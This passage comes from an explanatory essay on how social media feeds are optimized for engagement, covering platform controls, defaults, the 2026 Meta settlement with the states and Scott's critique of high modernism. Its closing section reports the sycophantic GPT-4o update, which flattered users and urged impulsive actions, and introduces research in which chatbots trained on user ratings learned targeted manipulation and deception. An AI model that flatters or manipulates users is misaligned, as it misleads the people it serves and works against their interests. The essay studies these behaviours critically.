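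Most platforms at the workshop said that, apart from following accounts, at most a few percent of users use such controls. Between 1% and 10% of Twitter users opted out of its ranked feed, according to 2022 research that Cunningham and colleagues cite. The share was higher among the volunteers in the 2023 experiment on X, perhaps partly because tabs are easier to notice than a setting.

A control that few people use can still improve everyone's feed if the company learns from it. Facebook's users pressed negative buttons only about 0.5% as often as positive ones. Facebook trained a model on small signals of dislike, such as closing a post with the "X" in its corner, and used the model's predictions to rank posts. The share of posts that people called worth their time rose by 3.3%, and "viral inflammatory content" fell by 8–10%. Users can also abuse such controls by reporting posts they want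 nobody to see, and some platforms limit how much these signals count.

Some staff at the workshop hoped that people would one day tell an AI assistant in ordinary language what feed they want. Users could then make requests that no menu covers, such as fewer arguments about schools but not fewer posts about them. Others doubted that users would write out a request when they don't even press a button. No platform had published results on whether people who reset or redesign their feeds end up more satisfied.

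### Why defaults reach more people

An optional tool has no effect until users complete several steps. Suppose 30% of users notice a break reminder in the settings, 30% of those think they need it, 25% of those switch it on, and 90% of those keep it. Only 2% of users would end up with the reminder. If the company switches it on for everybody, users keep it unless they notice it, object to it and find the setting to turn it off.

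The steps are also harder than they look to a designer. Meta's internal surveys found that young users thought it "overwhelming to try and change their notification settings". A person scrolling late at night is also in a poor position to decide to scroll less. In the model with two selves, her reflective self would have to set up the tool in advance, when the feed wasn't bothering her. Prompting people during a session or attaching a control to every post helps, and one platform used such methods to raise participation as much as tenfold.

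The default setting strongly affected how many Instagram users kept like counts hidden. When the counts were visible by default, 0.72% of users hid them. When they were hidden by default, 35% left them hidden. If the two groups were alike, about 65 in 100 users would choose to see the counts, 1 would choose to hide them, and the other 34 would keep whichever setting Instagram gave them, so it is hard to say what those 34 preferred.

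Meta made Take a Break the default for teenagers in September 2024, according to MyJoyOnline. In 2025, Meta said that 97% of users aged 13 to 15 had kept the default restrictions on their accounts. That is much higher than 35% partly because these users need a parent's consent to remove the restrictions. The 97% figure doesn't measure how many teenagers close the app when the Take a Break message appears.

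Unlike an option that users ignore, an effective default also reduces engagement. Volichenko testified that Instagram had earlier considered switching the reminder on for everyone and refused because it expected its core metrics to fall. This is one former employee's account, but it fits the way companies choose features. A reminder will pass an A/B test on time spent if two in a thousand teenagers use it, but fail if it persuades most of them to leave early. Meta changed the default only after the states had sued, and in August 2026 it agreed to stricter defaults for minors in a proposed settlement described by The National Law Review.

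### Which redesigns made people better off?

The table compares the redesigns by what companies or courts have made public.

| Redesign | Reach | Effect on use | What users reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube's predicted star ratings | All recommendations | Not published | Not published |
| "Worth your time" in Facebook's political ranking | Everyone in the test | Views of misinformation −12% | Not published |
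| Interest surveys in Facebook Reels | Everyone in the test | Engagement +5.2%, retention up | High ratings +5.4% |
| Pinterest's rewards for deeper sessions | Everyone in the test | Successful sessions +0.36%, weekly users +0.1% | Not measured |
| Hidden likes on Instagram | 0.72% as an option, 35% as a default | Not published | Negative comparison −2%, well-being unchanged |
| Fewer Instagram notifications | Users the system selected | No decline in engagement | Not published |
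| Take a Break | 0.2% to 1.8% as an option, most young teenagers as a default | Not published | Not published |
| Controls over the feed | A few percent at most | Not published | Not published |

Hiding likes was the only redesign that improved a measure of how people felt, and the improvement was small and specific. Staff at the workshop thought this was typical, and one platform described its experience as "a narrow scope works". Platforms can reduce unwanted messages from strangers to teenagers, but making teenagers happier in general is difficult. Changes to ranking usually move broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months.

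Effects that small are hard to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations (SD) at the usual 5% significance level, an experiment needs about 16/d² people in each group. That is 6,400 people per group for 0.05 SD and 160,000 for 0.01 SD. Most academic experiments are too small to detect an effect of 0.01 SD.

In 2018, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people and found no difference in general well-being between users who had its "meaningful social interactions" ranking and a group kept off it for six months. If the groups were of equal size, the survey would probably have detected even a change of about 0.02 standard deviations. The result became public only through a leaked internal document.

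Companies could easily run the same check on newer redesigns. Meta tested its Reels survey model on more than 10 million people. If 1 in 100 of them had answered a question about their mood, Meta would have had another sample of 100,000. It would also have needed to check that the new ranking hadn't changed who was willing to answer.

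## Was the business model at fault, or the method?

Instagram, TikTok and X are free to use and earn most of their money from advertisements. They earn more when people scroll for longer, so they have a reason to keep people scrolling past the point where they would like to stop. The incentive explanation blames this business model for what goes wrong with feeds. The inference explanation blames the method of inferring what people want from what they do, because behaviour is a misleading guide whatever the company's incentives.

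The two explanations lead to different predictions about a feed without advertising. If incentives cause the trouble, a subscription service or a public broadcaster should escape it. If the cause is inferring what users value from clicks and viewing time, those services will have the same trouble for as long as they use that method. The predictions also differ for a company that discovers its users regret its most gripping posts. It would gladly remove the posts if it had shown them by mistake, but keep them if it had shown them for the money.

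### One user, two business models

In the two-selves model of Kleinberg and colleagues, the woman on the train gains 1 from each of the ten posts she wanted and loses 1 on each extra post. She is therefore 10 better off after ten posts but no better off after twenty.

Suppose a company can change only how gripping its posts are. The table compares a free feed, which earns money from every post a user views, with a subscription feed whose fee works out at 4 per visit.

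| Source of income | What the company knows | Posts per visit | Value to her before the fee | Value after the fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Only her behaviour | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Advertising | What she values | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Subscription | Only her behaviour | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| Subscription | What she values | 10 | 10 | 6 |

The advertising company makes its posts more gripping until the user is about to delete the app. It would do the same if it knew what she values, because it earns twice as much from twenty posts as from ten. A subscription company that sees only her behaviour mistakes longer sessions for better ones, so it also makes its posts more gripping. It has to stop sooner, at sixteen posts, because she cancels once a visit is worth less to her than the fee. A subscription company that knows what she values gives her ten posts, which also makes commercial sense because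 she would pay up to 10 for that visit.

In this example, better information alone changes nothing. A new source of income alone shortens her visits but leaves her no better off after the fee. The two together solve the problem. The example is simpler than a real market, where she could switch to a rival feed that treated her better. But it shows that both explanations can be true at once, and that fixing one cause may achieve little while the other remains.

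### Evidence about incentives

Companies have turned down changes that their own staff thought would help users. Facebook's managers resisted fixes that would lower its interaction metric, and a former data scientist testified that Instagram rejected default break reminders for a similar reason. The companies didn't make these decisions out of ignorance, since their staff had already identified the problem and proposed a remedy.

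Testimony from the states' trial against Meta in Oakland, California, in August 2026 supports the same conclusion. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineer, said the company's culture was obsessed with increasing user numbers, according to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026). He also said internal studies found that young users had harmful experiences far more often than Meta admitted publicly. Béjar was a witness for the states, Meta denied the allegations, and the case ended before a verdict. In a separate case earlier that year, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming one young user and ordered them to pay a combined $6 million, according to The Straits Times' *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (2026). That verdict concerned one person's injuries and doesn't establish why the companies designed their products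 as they did.

Wanting more users is also weak evidence against advertising in particular, because subscription services want more users too, and a charity that believes in its product might. The leaked documents and the testimony all come from companies funded by advertising, so we can't use them to compare those companies with others.

### Evidence about inference

In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, engagement misleads even a company that wants only to make its users happy. This shows that good intentions aren't enough, though the model can't show whether real companies have them.

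Netflix shows that a company can optimize engagement without depending on advertising. An extra hour of viewing brings in no extra money from an ad-free subscriber who would have stayed anyway, yet the study of Netflix's recommender evaluated it by engagement. Netflix isn't a pure case, since it has also sold a cheaper plan with advertisements since 2022. The study also didn't establish whether subscribers regret what they watch, so it shows that a subscription business can use the same method, but not that the same harm follows.

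The Bluesky trial is better evidence on harm. The researchers who built its feeds had no advertising to sell, but ranking posts by predicted engagement increased moral outrage. However, they kept that ranking for eight weeks because they were running an experiment. A public-spirited organization might have been more willing than an advertising company to drop it after seeing the results.

### Cheap repairs and expensive ones

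Several improvements have not reduced engagement, including ranking Meta's Reels using surveys, giving Facebook's "angry" reaction zero weight and demoting borderline nudity. An advertising company had good reason to make such changes years earlier, so the most likely reason for the delay is that it didn't know they would work, which favours the inference explanation.

But these cases are a biased sample. Companies choose which experiments to publish and which changes to launch, and a change that cut engagement by 5% would probably never have launched. Outside researchers, who had no such reason to be selective, got mixed results. Hiding toxic posts reduced time on Facebook. The feeds in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge barely changed use, but they also didn't improve users' reported experience.

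The two bodies of evidence are consistent if they describe different faults. Bad inference explains the faults that a company could fix without hurting its business, and incentives explain why it is reluctant to fix the others. The "angry" reaction fits neither pattern well, because staff had proposed a fix that didn't hurt the business, yet managers held back for more than a year. Outsiders can't estimate how many faults have each cause without seeing the experiments companies ran on changes they rejected.

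### The settlement between Meta and the states

Outside pressure can help separate the explanations, because a court or government can change what a company gains from attention without teaching it anything about its users. On 26 August 2026, in the second week of the Oakland trial, Meta settled with 51 U.S. state and territorial attorneys general. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers approved the agreement within hours. Meta admitted no wrongdoing (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*).

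The Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2026) puts the payment at $12.2 billion to $17.1 billion, depending on whether rival companies agree to similar terms. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) gives slightly higher figures. Meta will pay over ten years and must keep most of the product changes in place for that long. The changes apply by default to users under 18 in the participating states. The table shows the terms that depend on rivals. Its payment figures come from Meta, and its limits come from the summary in the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026).

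| Term | Meta alone | If rivals accept similar terms |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit for Facebook and Instagram together | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| Night-time block | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
| Total payment | About $12.7 billion | About $18 billion |

Only a parent can lift the time limit or the night-time block, and neither applies to direct messages. Meta will also hide like counts from teenagers, mute most notifications during school hours, and prompt teenagers after every 15 minutes of continuous use.

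The daily limit changes Meta's incentives only for heavy users. Suppose a new ranking would make teenagers scroll 10% longer. Without a limit, a teenager who spends three hours a day on the apps would add 18 minutes, but under a two-hour limit she would add none. One who spends an hour a day would still add six minutes, so Meta has as much reason as before to make her feed more gripping. A one-hour limit would remove that reason too.

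Meta can still rank by engagement within the two hours. Only one of the main terms deals directly with the inference problem. It lets teenagers choose a feed that isn't personalized and lets parents require it. Most people ignore such options, as Twitter users did when they could opt out of the ranked feed. Meta says it will periodically remind teenagers about the option, which may persuade more of them to use it.

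An independent auditor will have broad access to Meta's information and can take concerns to the attorneys general. The agreement also bans misleading statements about safety features. According to the National Law Review, the attorneys general can enforce this ban without proving a separate breach of consumer law. The ban could apply to selective figures like the ones Instagram gave for its break reminder.

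James Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, told Bansal and Hendrix's publication that the settlement proves "the prospect of paying real money works". The states were seeking roughly $200 billion in penalties, according to *Unpacking Meta’s Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (Calvert, 2026). Steyer's reading is reasonable for changes like blocking the apps at midnight, because Meta didn't need to discover anything new about teenagers to do that. But the threat of penalties wouldn't necessarily produce a better ranking, which requires knowledge as well as willingness.

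### What the terms imply about competition

Teenagers need the same amount of sleep whether or not TikTok also limits their use, so the weaker limits for Meta acting alone need some other justification. Meta argues that teenagers who reach a limit on one app move to another. Suppose a girl spends 90 minutes a day on Instagram and 90 on TikTok. If only Instagram stops her after an hour, she may spend the other 30 minutes on TikTok. Instagram would then lose a third of her time, and she would still scroll for three hours. If both apps stop her after an hour, her total falls to two hours and neither company gains on the other.

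The 2020 deactivation experiment gives this argument some support, at least for adults, since people who left Instagram didn't measurably reduce their total app use. If teenagers behave the same way, a company that acts alone loses business and helps its users very little, so even well-meaning managers would hesitate. A company funded by advertising would lose revenue immediately, but a subscription company would also worry about losing customers to a less restrictive rival.

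The payment terms add another motive. On Meta's figures, it will release the last $5.3 billion only if YouTube and TikTok each adopt a one-hour limit, a night-time block and age checks, and each pay about $5.3 billion. (Some of the states' accounts also name Snapchat.) If both rivals did so, the states would collect about another $16 billion, more than Meta has guaranteed. Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, calls this a bounty for imposing rules on Meta's competitors and says she has found no precedent for it.

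Meta's clause resembles the American tobacco settlement of 1998 in that a company pays less while its rivals stay out. But a tobacco company pays less only if it loses market share to firms that never signed, whereas Meta keeps its $5.3 billion even if it never loses a user to TikTok. Gioino (2026), in *Don’t praise Meta ‘for what the court orders them to do’*, contrasts the two but overstates the difference when she says that Meta's clause works the opposite way.

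The clause is not a clear admission that competition kept Meta from protecting teenagers, because Meta would benefit from binding its rivals in any case. Calvert reports that some critics call the settlement "regulatory capture via litigation". Jess Nall, a lawyer who defends technology companies, told Gioino that the clause also suits Meta's argument throughout the litigation that nobody can prove which platform harmed a teenager who used several. The $5.3 billion is also too small to show how much Meta fears its rivals. Spread over ten years, it is about $530 million a year, less than 1% of Meta's profits, which NPR puts at roughly $16 billion a quarter.

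### After the settlement

A month later, TikTok reached a settlement with Alabama, which had also signed Meta's. Keller considers TikTok's product commitments fairly weak compared with Meta's. TikTok pays Alabama $116.2 million at first and another $183.8 million if enough other states settle with it. Alabama therefore has a reason to recruit other states to TikTok's terms, even though Meta's agreement gives the states a reason to hold TikTok to Meta's terms. If the weaker terms spread, Meta could argue that its rivals still have an advantage, and the stricter limits might never take effect.

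Three states stayed out of the Meta agreement. Texas settled separately for $1 billion, Florida is still suing, and New Mexico has won its own cases, including one over harms to children. New Mexico's largest award, $25 billion in October, was for deceiving users about their data and did not concern the feed.

Thousands of private lawsuits also continue. By early November, Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube had settled with two young plaintiffs whose claims were about to go to trial in Los Angeles. The Straits Times notes that settling before trial spares executives from testifying and keeps internal documents out of public view. Much of the evidence about incentives has come from such documents and testimony, so outsiders learn less about companies' motives when cases settle before trial.

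*State AGs Tell Congress $17B Meta Deal Didn't Go Far Enough* (Aaro, 2026) reports that nearly all the state attorneys general have since asked Congress for stronger protections for minors. Legislation would bind every company, which would address Meta's complaint about its rivals. But Keller argues that the First Amendment bars many of the proposed state laws, and that settlements let governments get around the amendment without giving users, including children, a chance to object.

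### Europe and Australia

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires all the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, however they earn their money. It applies even to Wikipedia, which carries no advertising. In February 2026 the European Commission, which enforces the Act, announced preliminary findings that TikTok's addictive design breaches it, as Bernard mentions. A company can contest preliminary findings before the Commission decides. The case is about what TikTok's design does to users, so even a final decision against the company might not reveal whether greed or bad inference produced the design.

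In September 2026, Australia's government was moving ahead with a plan to change the method more directly, by giving people a chronological feed unless they opt in to a ranked one (Hutchinson 2026, *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?*). Meta and other companies have long replied to such ideas that users say they prefer chronological feeds but always engage less with them. The experiments on Facebook and Instagram confirm that people spend less time on a chronological feed, but that doesn't show that they are worse off.

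Australia's plan would turn off ranking by default but keep the business model. If bad inference is the main problem, users who keep the default should be better off even though the companies still sell advertising. If incentives are the main problem, companies will look for other ways to hold attention, such as sending more notifications or pressing people to switch the ranking back on, and users will gain little. Trials of chronological feeds so far give no strong reason to expect happier users. But those trials changed the feeds of a few people at a time, while a national default would also change which posts are worth making.

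No published data yet show whether any of these measures has made users better off. The Meta settlement is only a few months old, and Australia's proposal was still a plan in September. Florida is outside the settlement and neighbouring Georgia is inside it, so if Meta doesn't apply the same limits in Florida, researchers could compare how teenagers' sleep and mood change in the two states. They would also need to record time on TikTok and YouTube, because teenagers who spend less time on Instagram might spend more on those apps instead.

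## Does tailoring to each person avoid the failures of plans imposed on everyone?

Someone who designs a feed for two billion people, like a government planner, can't get to know the people they affect, so they act on a few things they can count. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James Scott tried to explain why so many such schemes went wrong, including Soviet collective farms and the forced resettlement of Tanzanian farmers into planned villages. Those schemes treated everyone alike, so personalization might seem to avoid the problem.

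### Scott's account of failed plans

Scott argues that the worst disasters needed four things at once. Officials replaced local customs about land, names and measures with standard categories they could record centrally, which he calls making a society "legible". They were confident that experts could redesign social life scientifically to improve the human condition, a belief he calls high modernism. The state was willing to force the design on people, and war, revolution or colonial rule had left those people too weak to resist.

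The plans failed because they excluded what Scott calls mētis, a Greek word for knowledge that comes only from practice, such as a farmer's feel for his own fields. Every working system relies on some of it, which is why workers who "work to rule", doing exactly what the written rules require, can almost stop a factory.

Scott's opening example is the scientific forestry that began in Prussia and Saxony in the late eighteenth century. Officials valued forests mainly for timber revenue. Foresters drew up tables of how much wood a standard tree of each size would yield, then planted forests to match, with a single species in straight rows and no undergrowth. Norway spruce did so well in the first generation, which could take eighty years to mature, that foresters around the world copied the method. Peasants lost grazing, food and medicines, none of which were in the tables. Timber production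 later fell too, by 20 to 30 percent over two or three generations of pure spruce, according to an account Scott quotes. The first trees had lived off soil that the old mixed forest had built up, and the foresters had cleared away much of what renewed that soil.

Scott denies making a general case against planning. He sees standard categories as ordinary tools of government, as necessary for social welfare as for tyranny.

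### The case that feeds are different

A defender of personalization can point out that feeds differ from imposed plans on each of these points. Each person gets a different feed, so one may see mostly birds and another mostly tax arguments. Engineers find out within weeks whether a change worked, while foresters waited a century. Users can delete the app without police intervention, and no official decides how they ought to live.

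The argument also has a theoretical basis. In *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots*, the economist DeLong (1999) reads Scott's book as the end of the Austrian school's long struggle against central planning. Friedrich Hayek, the school's best-known member, argued that central planners can't use the knowledge scattered among millions of people, while a market can. On this view, a feed resembles a market more than a plan, because it combines many small choices that nobody directs.

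A reader makes a related point in a comment on Programmable Mutter's *High Modernism made our world*, an essay that Henry Farrell, a professor of international affairs, wrote after Scott's death in 2024. The reader suggests that start-ups have a folk art for discovering mētis, in which they try rough products on real people, see what people do, and scale up whatever works.

### Different feeds, one measure of success

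Personalization changes what each user sees, but the company measures success the same way for everyone. A forester who gave every tree its own fertilizer and spacing but still judged the forest by its timber would probably grow more timber, but the peasants would still lose their grazing.

Tailoring can make the result worse if the target is wrong. Suppose there are five kinds of video, and each kind keeps a different 200 people out of 1,000 awake later than they would like. A television channel that showed one kind to everybody would keep 200 people up. A feed that learned which kind keeps each person up could do so to all 1,000. Personalization multiplies the benefits of a good target in the same way.

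A company could in principle tailor the target too, but it would then struggle to add up the results. In *Value Capture*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024) gives an old example of this problem from the historian Theodore Porter. The English once measured land in hides. A hide was enough land to support a family, so it was smaller in a fertile valley than on poor ground, and only local people could judge its size. Distant officials needed a unit that meant the same everywhere, so they preferred the acre, although acreage is a worse guide to what the land can provide.

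A company running an A/B test, like officials measuring land, needs units it can add up. Minutes spent and replies posted are like acres, because engineers can total them across millions of users without knowing what any of them meant to anybody. A survey question such as "Did you get what you came for?" would be more like a hide, an old English unit based on the land needed to support a household. Each person would answer by her own standard, and the company could still count the answers. But few people answer surveys, and some would misjudge what was good for them.

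*Meaning Is Not A Metric* (2025) proposes that language models could make human meaning itself legible to large institutions, including social media platforms. This might reduce the loss of detail that Scott and Nguyen describe. Somebody would still have to decide how the platform should use what it learned.

### Fast feedback about behaviour

The effects of a change appear sooner in a feed than in a forest. X could cut the weight on replies and see the effect within days. But the system learns only from what it records, and on X an angry reply to a post that offends someone's values can count as interest in more of the same. Measuring more often doesn't correct that mistake, just as weekly measurements of the first spruces would only have shown the foresters that the trees were growing well.

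In *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism* (2023), Farrell and the sociologist Marion Fourcade argue that machine learning also changes who can respond to a system's mistakes. They call the use of machine learning to organize social, economic and political life "high-tech modernism". They say that it sorts people as a bureaucracy does and adjusts itself as a market does. They accept that its categories are much finer than the old ones. Netflix, for instance, places viewers in more than 2,000 "microcommunities" and keeps reassigning them based on their choices.

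But people can argue with a category only if they know it exists. American lenders once marked poor, mostly Black neighbourhoods as bad risks, a practice called redlining. Anyone could see it on a map, so people could organize against it. Credit scores replaced it with a separate number for each person, and people who scored badly had more trouble seeing that they shared a grievance. Similarly, the woman on the train can object to a post in her feed, but she can't easily object to being treated as a person who enjoys quarrels, because she doesn't know the system treats her that way.

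Farrell and Fourcade add that the hierarchy remains but is harder to see. The company chooses what the algorithm maximizes, then presents the outcome as what people wanted. Technology companies do this when they answer calls for chronological feeds by pointing out that people engage less with such feeds.

### Objections to "high-tech modernism"

In *Seeing Like a Platform*, Törnberg and Uitermark (2025) argue that industrial-age power treated society as a machine to build from a blueprint, while digital power treats it as a living thing to herd and nudge. The second description fits A/B testing better than "modernism" does, because engineers who test every change don't assume they know in advance what will work. That doesn't make the feeds harmless, since Törnberg and Uitermark also argue that talk of self-organization can hide new kinds of domination.

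In *High-Tech Modernism*, the economist William Janeway (2023) replied to Farrell and Fourcade. He thinks their account fits the capitalist West but would need changes for China or Russia. He also thinks they say too little about the weaknesses of machine learning. Larger datasets contain more accidental correlations, and finding a pattern doesn't reveal what it means. A feed might detect that a man lingers on posts about dementia, but not whether he is curious, frightened or looking after his mother.

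Janeway also complains that Farrell and Fourcade neglect political resistance. Events since 2023 support him. American states have won limits on teenagers' use of Meta's apps, and Australia plans to make chronological feeds the default. But much of the evidence against the companies came from leaked documents and courtroom testimony, as Farrell and Fourcade would expect if ordinary users can't see how a feed sorts them.

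In his Programmable Mutter essay, Farrell leaves open whether machine learning can capture some of the unspoken knowledge that Scott valued. The evidence so far is mixed. Personalization helped Netflix find the right audience for its titles, but Twitter's algorithm seems to have added less than people's own choices of whom to follow. Someone who follows a dull but reliable local reporter is using knowledge about their own life that may never show up in their clicks.

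### Leaving

Tanzanian farmers had to move into the planned villages even if they disliked them. In the chapter *Authoritarian High Modernism*, Scott writes that companies also simplify the world to suit themselves, but that only the state seeks a monopoly on legitimate force. He adds in the book's introduction that "for capitalists, simplification must pay". A feed that drives its users away loses money, while a government can keep a failing farm going for decades.

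Being able to quit protects users from the worst outcomes but doesn't guarantee them much benefit. A company can take away nearly everything a user gains from a visit before she has reason to quit. She may also stay only because her friends do, like the students who wanted money to leave TikTok by themselves but would have paid for everyone to leave together. Switching to a chronological tab is easier because she can keep her friends, but the posts she reads there are still by people who write for the ranked feed.

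The option to leave doesn't give users a say either. Scott credits three things with restraining high modernism in liberal democracies: the belief in a private sphere where officials had no business, economists' argument that an economy was too complex to run in detail, and, most importantly, representative institutions, which let people push back without emigrating. Users don't elect the people who set X's weights. They can vote for legislators who regulate X, but that process is slow, and engineers can change the weights in an afternoon.

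### Value capture

A company can influence what people aim for without holding any view of the good life. Nguyen calls one way this happens "value capture". Someone whose values are rich, subtle or still forming enters a setting that offers a simple version of them, usually a number. That version comes to dominate her decisions without her adapting it to her own life. For example, people join Twitter to have fun and connect with others, then come to care more about likes, retweets and followers. Nguyen has now written a book, *The Score: How to Stop Playing Somebody Else's Game* (Daily Nous, *Value Capture in Philosophy*, 2026).

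Nguyen thinks the main problem is that a platform's measures fit individual users poorly. People find out what suits them by trying a goal and noticing how their life goes while they pursue it. When he took up rock climbing, he tried to climb ever harder routes and was miserable. He then aimed for elegant movement and began coming home happy. Users can't change what a platform counts in this way. Someone who posts photographs of birds may care more about one comment from an expert than about a hundred likes from strangers, but the site still shows her the same kinds of totals it shows everyone else.

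Nguyen's best evidence comes from outside social media. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied what happened after a magazine began ranking American law schools. Many applicants stopped asking what kind of legal education they wanted and simply tried to get into the highest-ranked school. The schools also tried to raise their rank, but Nguyen notes that they might have done so without changing their values, because a lower rank meant fewer donations and applicants.

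The Polish party that said it turned negative because of Facebook's algorithm was responding to an incentive, and could do so while disliking the result. Facebook's managers are a better candidate for value capture, because they adopted the "meaningful social interactions" metric for users' sake and then came to guard the metric itself. They may also have been protecting revenue, so the case isn't clear.

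Value capture applies less to people who only scroll, because they never see the ranking score and so can't adopt it as a goal. The numbers people are tempted to adopt as goals are the public counts of likes and followers, which a chronological feed can display just as prominently. Changing the ranking therefore wouldn't remove the problem, which comes mostly from showing these counts.

Nguyen raises several objections to his own argument. People often choose to be captured, as when they buy a step counter because they know it will make them walk. Everyone also gets their first values from other people. He answers that he is describing a drawback, which may be worth accepting, and that the problem is taking a value ready-made and never altering it. A person who sometimes asks whether counting steps is making her healthier hasn't been captured.

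A harder objection for feeds is that nobody has measured how many users this happens to. Instagram's test of hiding like counts left general well-being unchanged. That is some evidence against a large harm, but the test didn't measure what people were trying to achieve when they posted.

### How much of Scott's pattern is left

| Part of the pattern | The worst state schemes | Engagement-optimized feeds |
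|---|---|---|
| Simplified categories | Standard plots, names and measures | Standard counts of replies, clicks and seconds |
| Remaking the world to fit them | Forests in rows, planned villages | Posts that authors write to suit the ranking |
| Confidence | In the experts' design | In the metric, with designs open to testing |
| Power | Police and soldiers | Control over defaults and over which posts spread |
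| Resistance | A society too weak to fight back | Users with little information, but working courts and legislatures |
| Lost local knowledge | How to farm a particular place | Part of what users know about their own good |

The most important difference is that feeds don't coerce people. Scott held that a full disaster needs all four of his elements, and that in other cases people have to weigh harms against benefits. His account therefore gives no reason to expect a catastrophe from feeds, and the small average effects on adults' mood are consistent with that. The forest is a better warning than the collective farm because its losses built up for decades in things the foresters didn't count, but the analogy can't show that feeds are doing similar slow damage.

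Feeds also usually aren't built on a sincere plan for the people they affect. Farrell describes the "evangelism" of social media companies as a variety of high modernism, and cites a memo in which a Facebook executive wrote "We connect people. Period". But talk about connection doesn't determine how posts are ranked. An ordinary feed is closer to the early forestry, whose managers wanted revenue and weren't trying to improve the peasants. Facebook came nearer to high modernism with its 2018 redesign, because it announced a better way for people to spend their time and then enforced it through a points system.

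A company without a plan for its users doesn't impose on them a theory of how they should live, but it also makes no promise that they can hold it to. A government that moves farmers into villages to make them better off has failed if they go hungry, even if its production figures are good. A company that promises only to show people posts they will engage with can meet its target while their lives get worse.

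By these standards, Meta's settlement with the states resembles Scott's plans more than the feed does. It sets the same daily limit for every teenager, is backed by law, and is meant to help teenagers. Its measure is also crude, since a minute of learning guitar from a video counts the same as a minute of watching strangers fight. But parents can lift the limit, and the states negotiated it in a society where people can object. Scott thought that planners who had to bargain with organized citizens could produce useful reforms.

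## Are AI assistants repeating the pattern?

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT writes an answer to each request instead of ranking a pool of posts. But companies tune assistants, like feeds, on signs that users liked what they got. An assistant can also adapt to one person more closely than most feeds can, because people tell it what they think.

### How companies tune an assistant

Developers start with a language model trained to predict text, then train it on good answers written by people or other models. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely.

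The scores often come from comparisons. Annotators read two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer, and developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict their picks. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, a report on Meta's chatbots, use the standard formula:

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Each r is the score the reward model gives an answer. If two answers have equal scores, each should have a 50% chance of being preferred by an annotator. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the annotators' choices. Developers then train the assistant to write answers that score highly, usually with a penalty for differing too much from an earlier version of the assistant.

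Much of how OpenAI develops ChatGPT resembles how companies develop recommender feeds. OpenAI combines several reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users, and the weight it gives each one shapes how the model behaves. It then compares versions in A/B tests, using ratings and usage patterns.

Assistants have one advantage over feeds, which is that a comparison is a stated preference from someone who has read both answers. Critics of feeds have long asked companies to rely more on such judgments. But the annotator judges the answer right away. If a woman asks whether to leave her job, an annotator can tell whether the advice sounds sensible but not whether she will be glad of it a year later. In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue for assistants tuned to long-term well-being. They point out that results like these arrive late and are hard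 to observe, so training relies instead on whatever signal is plentiful.

Errors in the proxy are also more dangerous in an assistant than in a feed, because a feed can only promote posts that somebody has written, while an assistant can produce whatever wording scores best. Training will therefore tend to find the answers that the reward model overrates, including ones no person would have thought of writing.

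### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Researchers call this sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to flatter or agree with a user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests.

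The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers such ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But they can favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A modest change in weights can make a flattering answer outscore an honest one. Suppose the honest answer scores 0.7 on the main signal and 0.5 on predicted thumbs-up, while the flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If thumbs-up counts for 20% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, 0.66 to 0.58. If it counts for 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.66 to 0.62.

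OpenAI's tests of the new version mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's pre-launch tests did not include one for sycophancy. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided that the model was not behaving as it should. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. Facebook took years to reduce the weights that rewarded anger on its feed, while OpenAI acted within days, partly because it could go back to an older model and partly because the flattery was obvious. A smaller shift in the same direction might have passed the A/B test and stayed in place.

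This is OpenAI's own account, which it calls an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and added fresher data, and OpenAI thinks each change may have contributed. It published no experiment that removed only the thumbs-up signal, so the size of that signal's effect is unknown.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to block a launch over bad behaviour even when A/B tests looked good. Before the episode, the safety tests that could block a launch had mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, and OpenAI's research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the process. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter OpenAI account from the same week, says the update focused too much on short-term feedback. In it, OpenAI also promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Pinterest had a similar aim for its feed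 and ended up measuring how often people came back.

### Models that learned whom to flatter

Researchers had already shown, with simulated users, how training on ratings could go further wrong. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) took a small language model that its makers had trained to be safe and had it talk to users played by other language models. They repeatedly retrained it on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings those users gave. The table shows the four settings.

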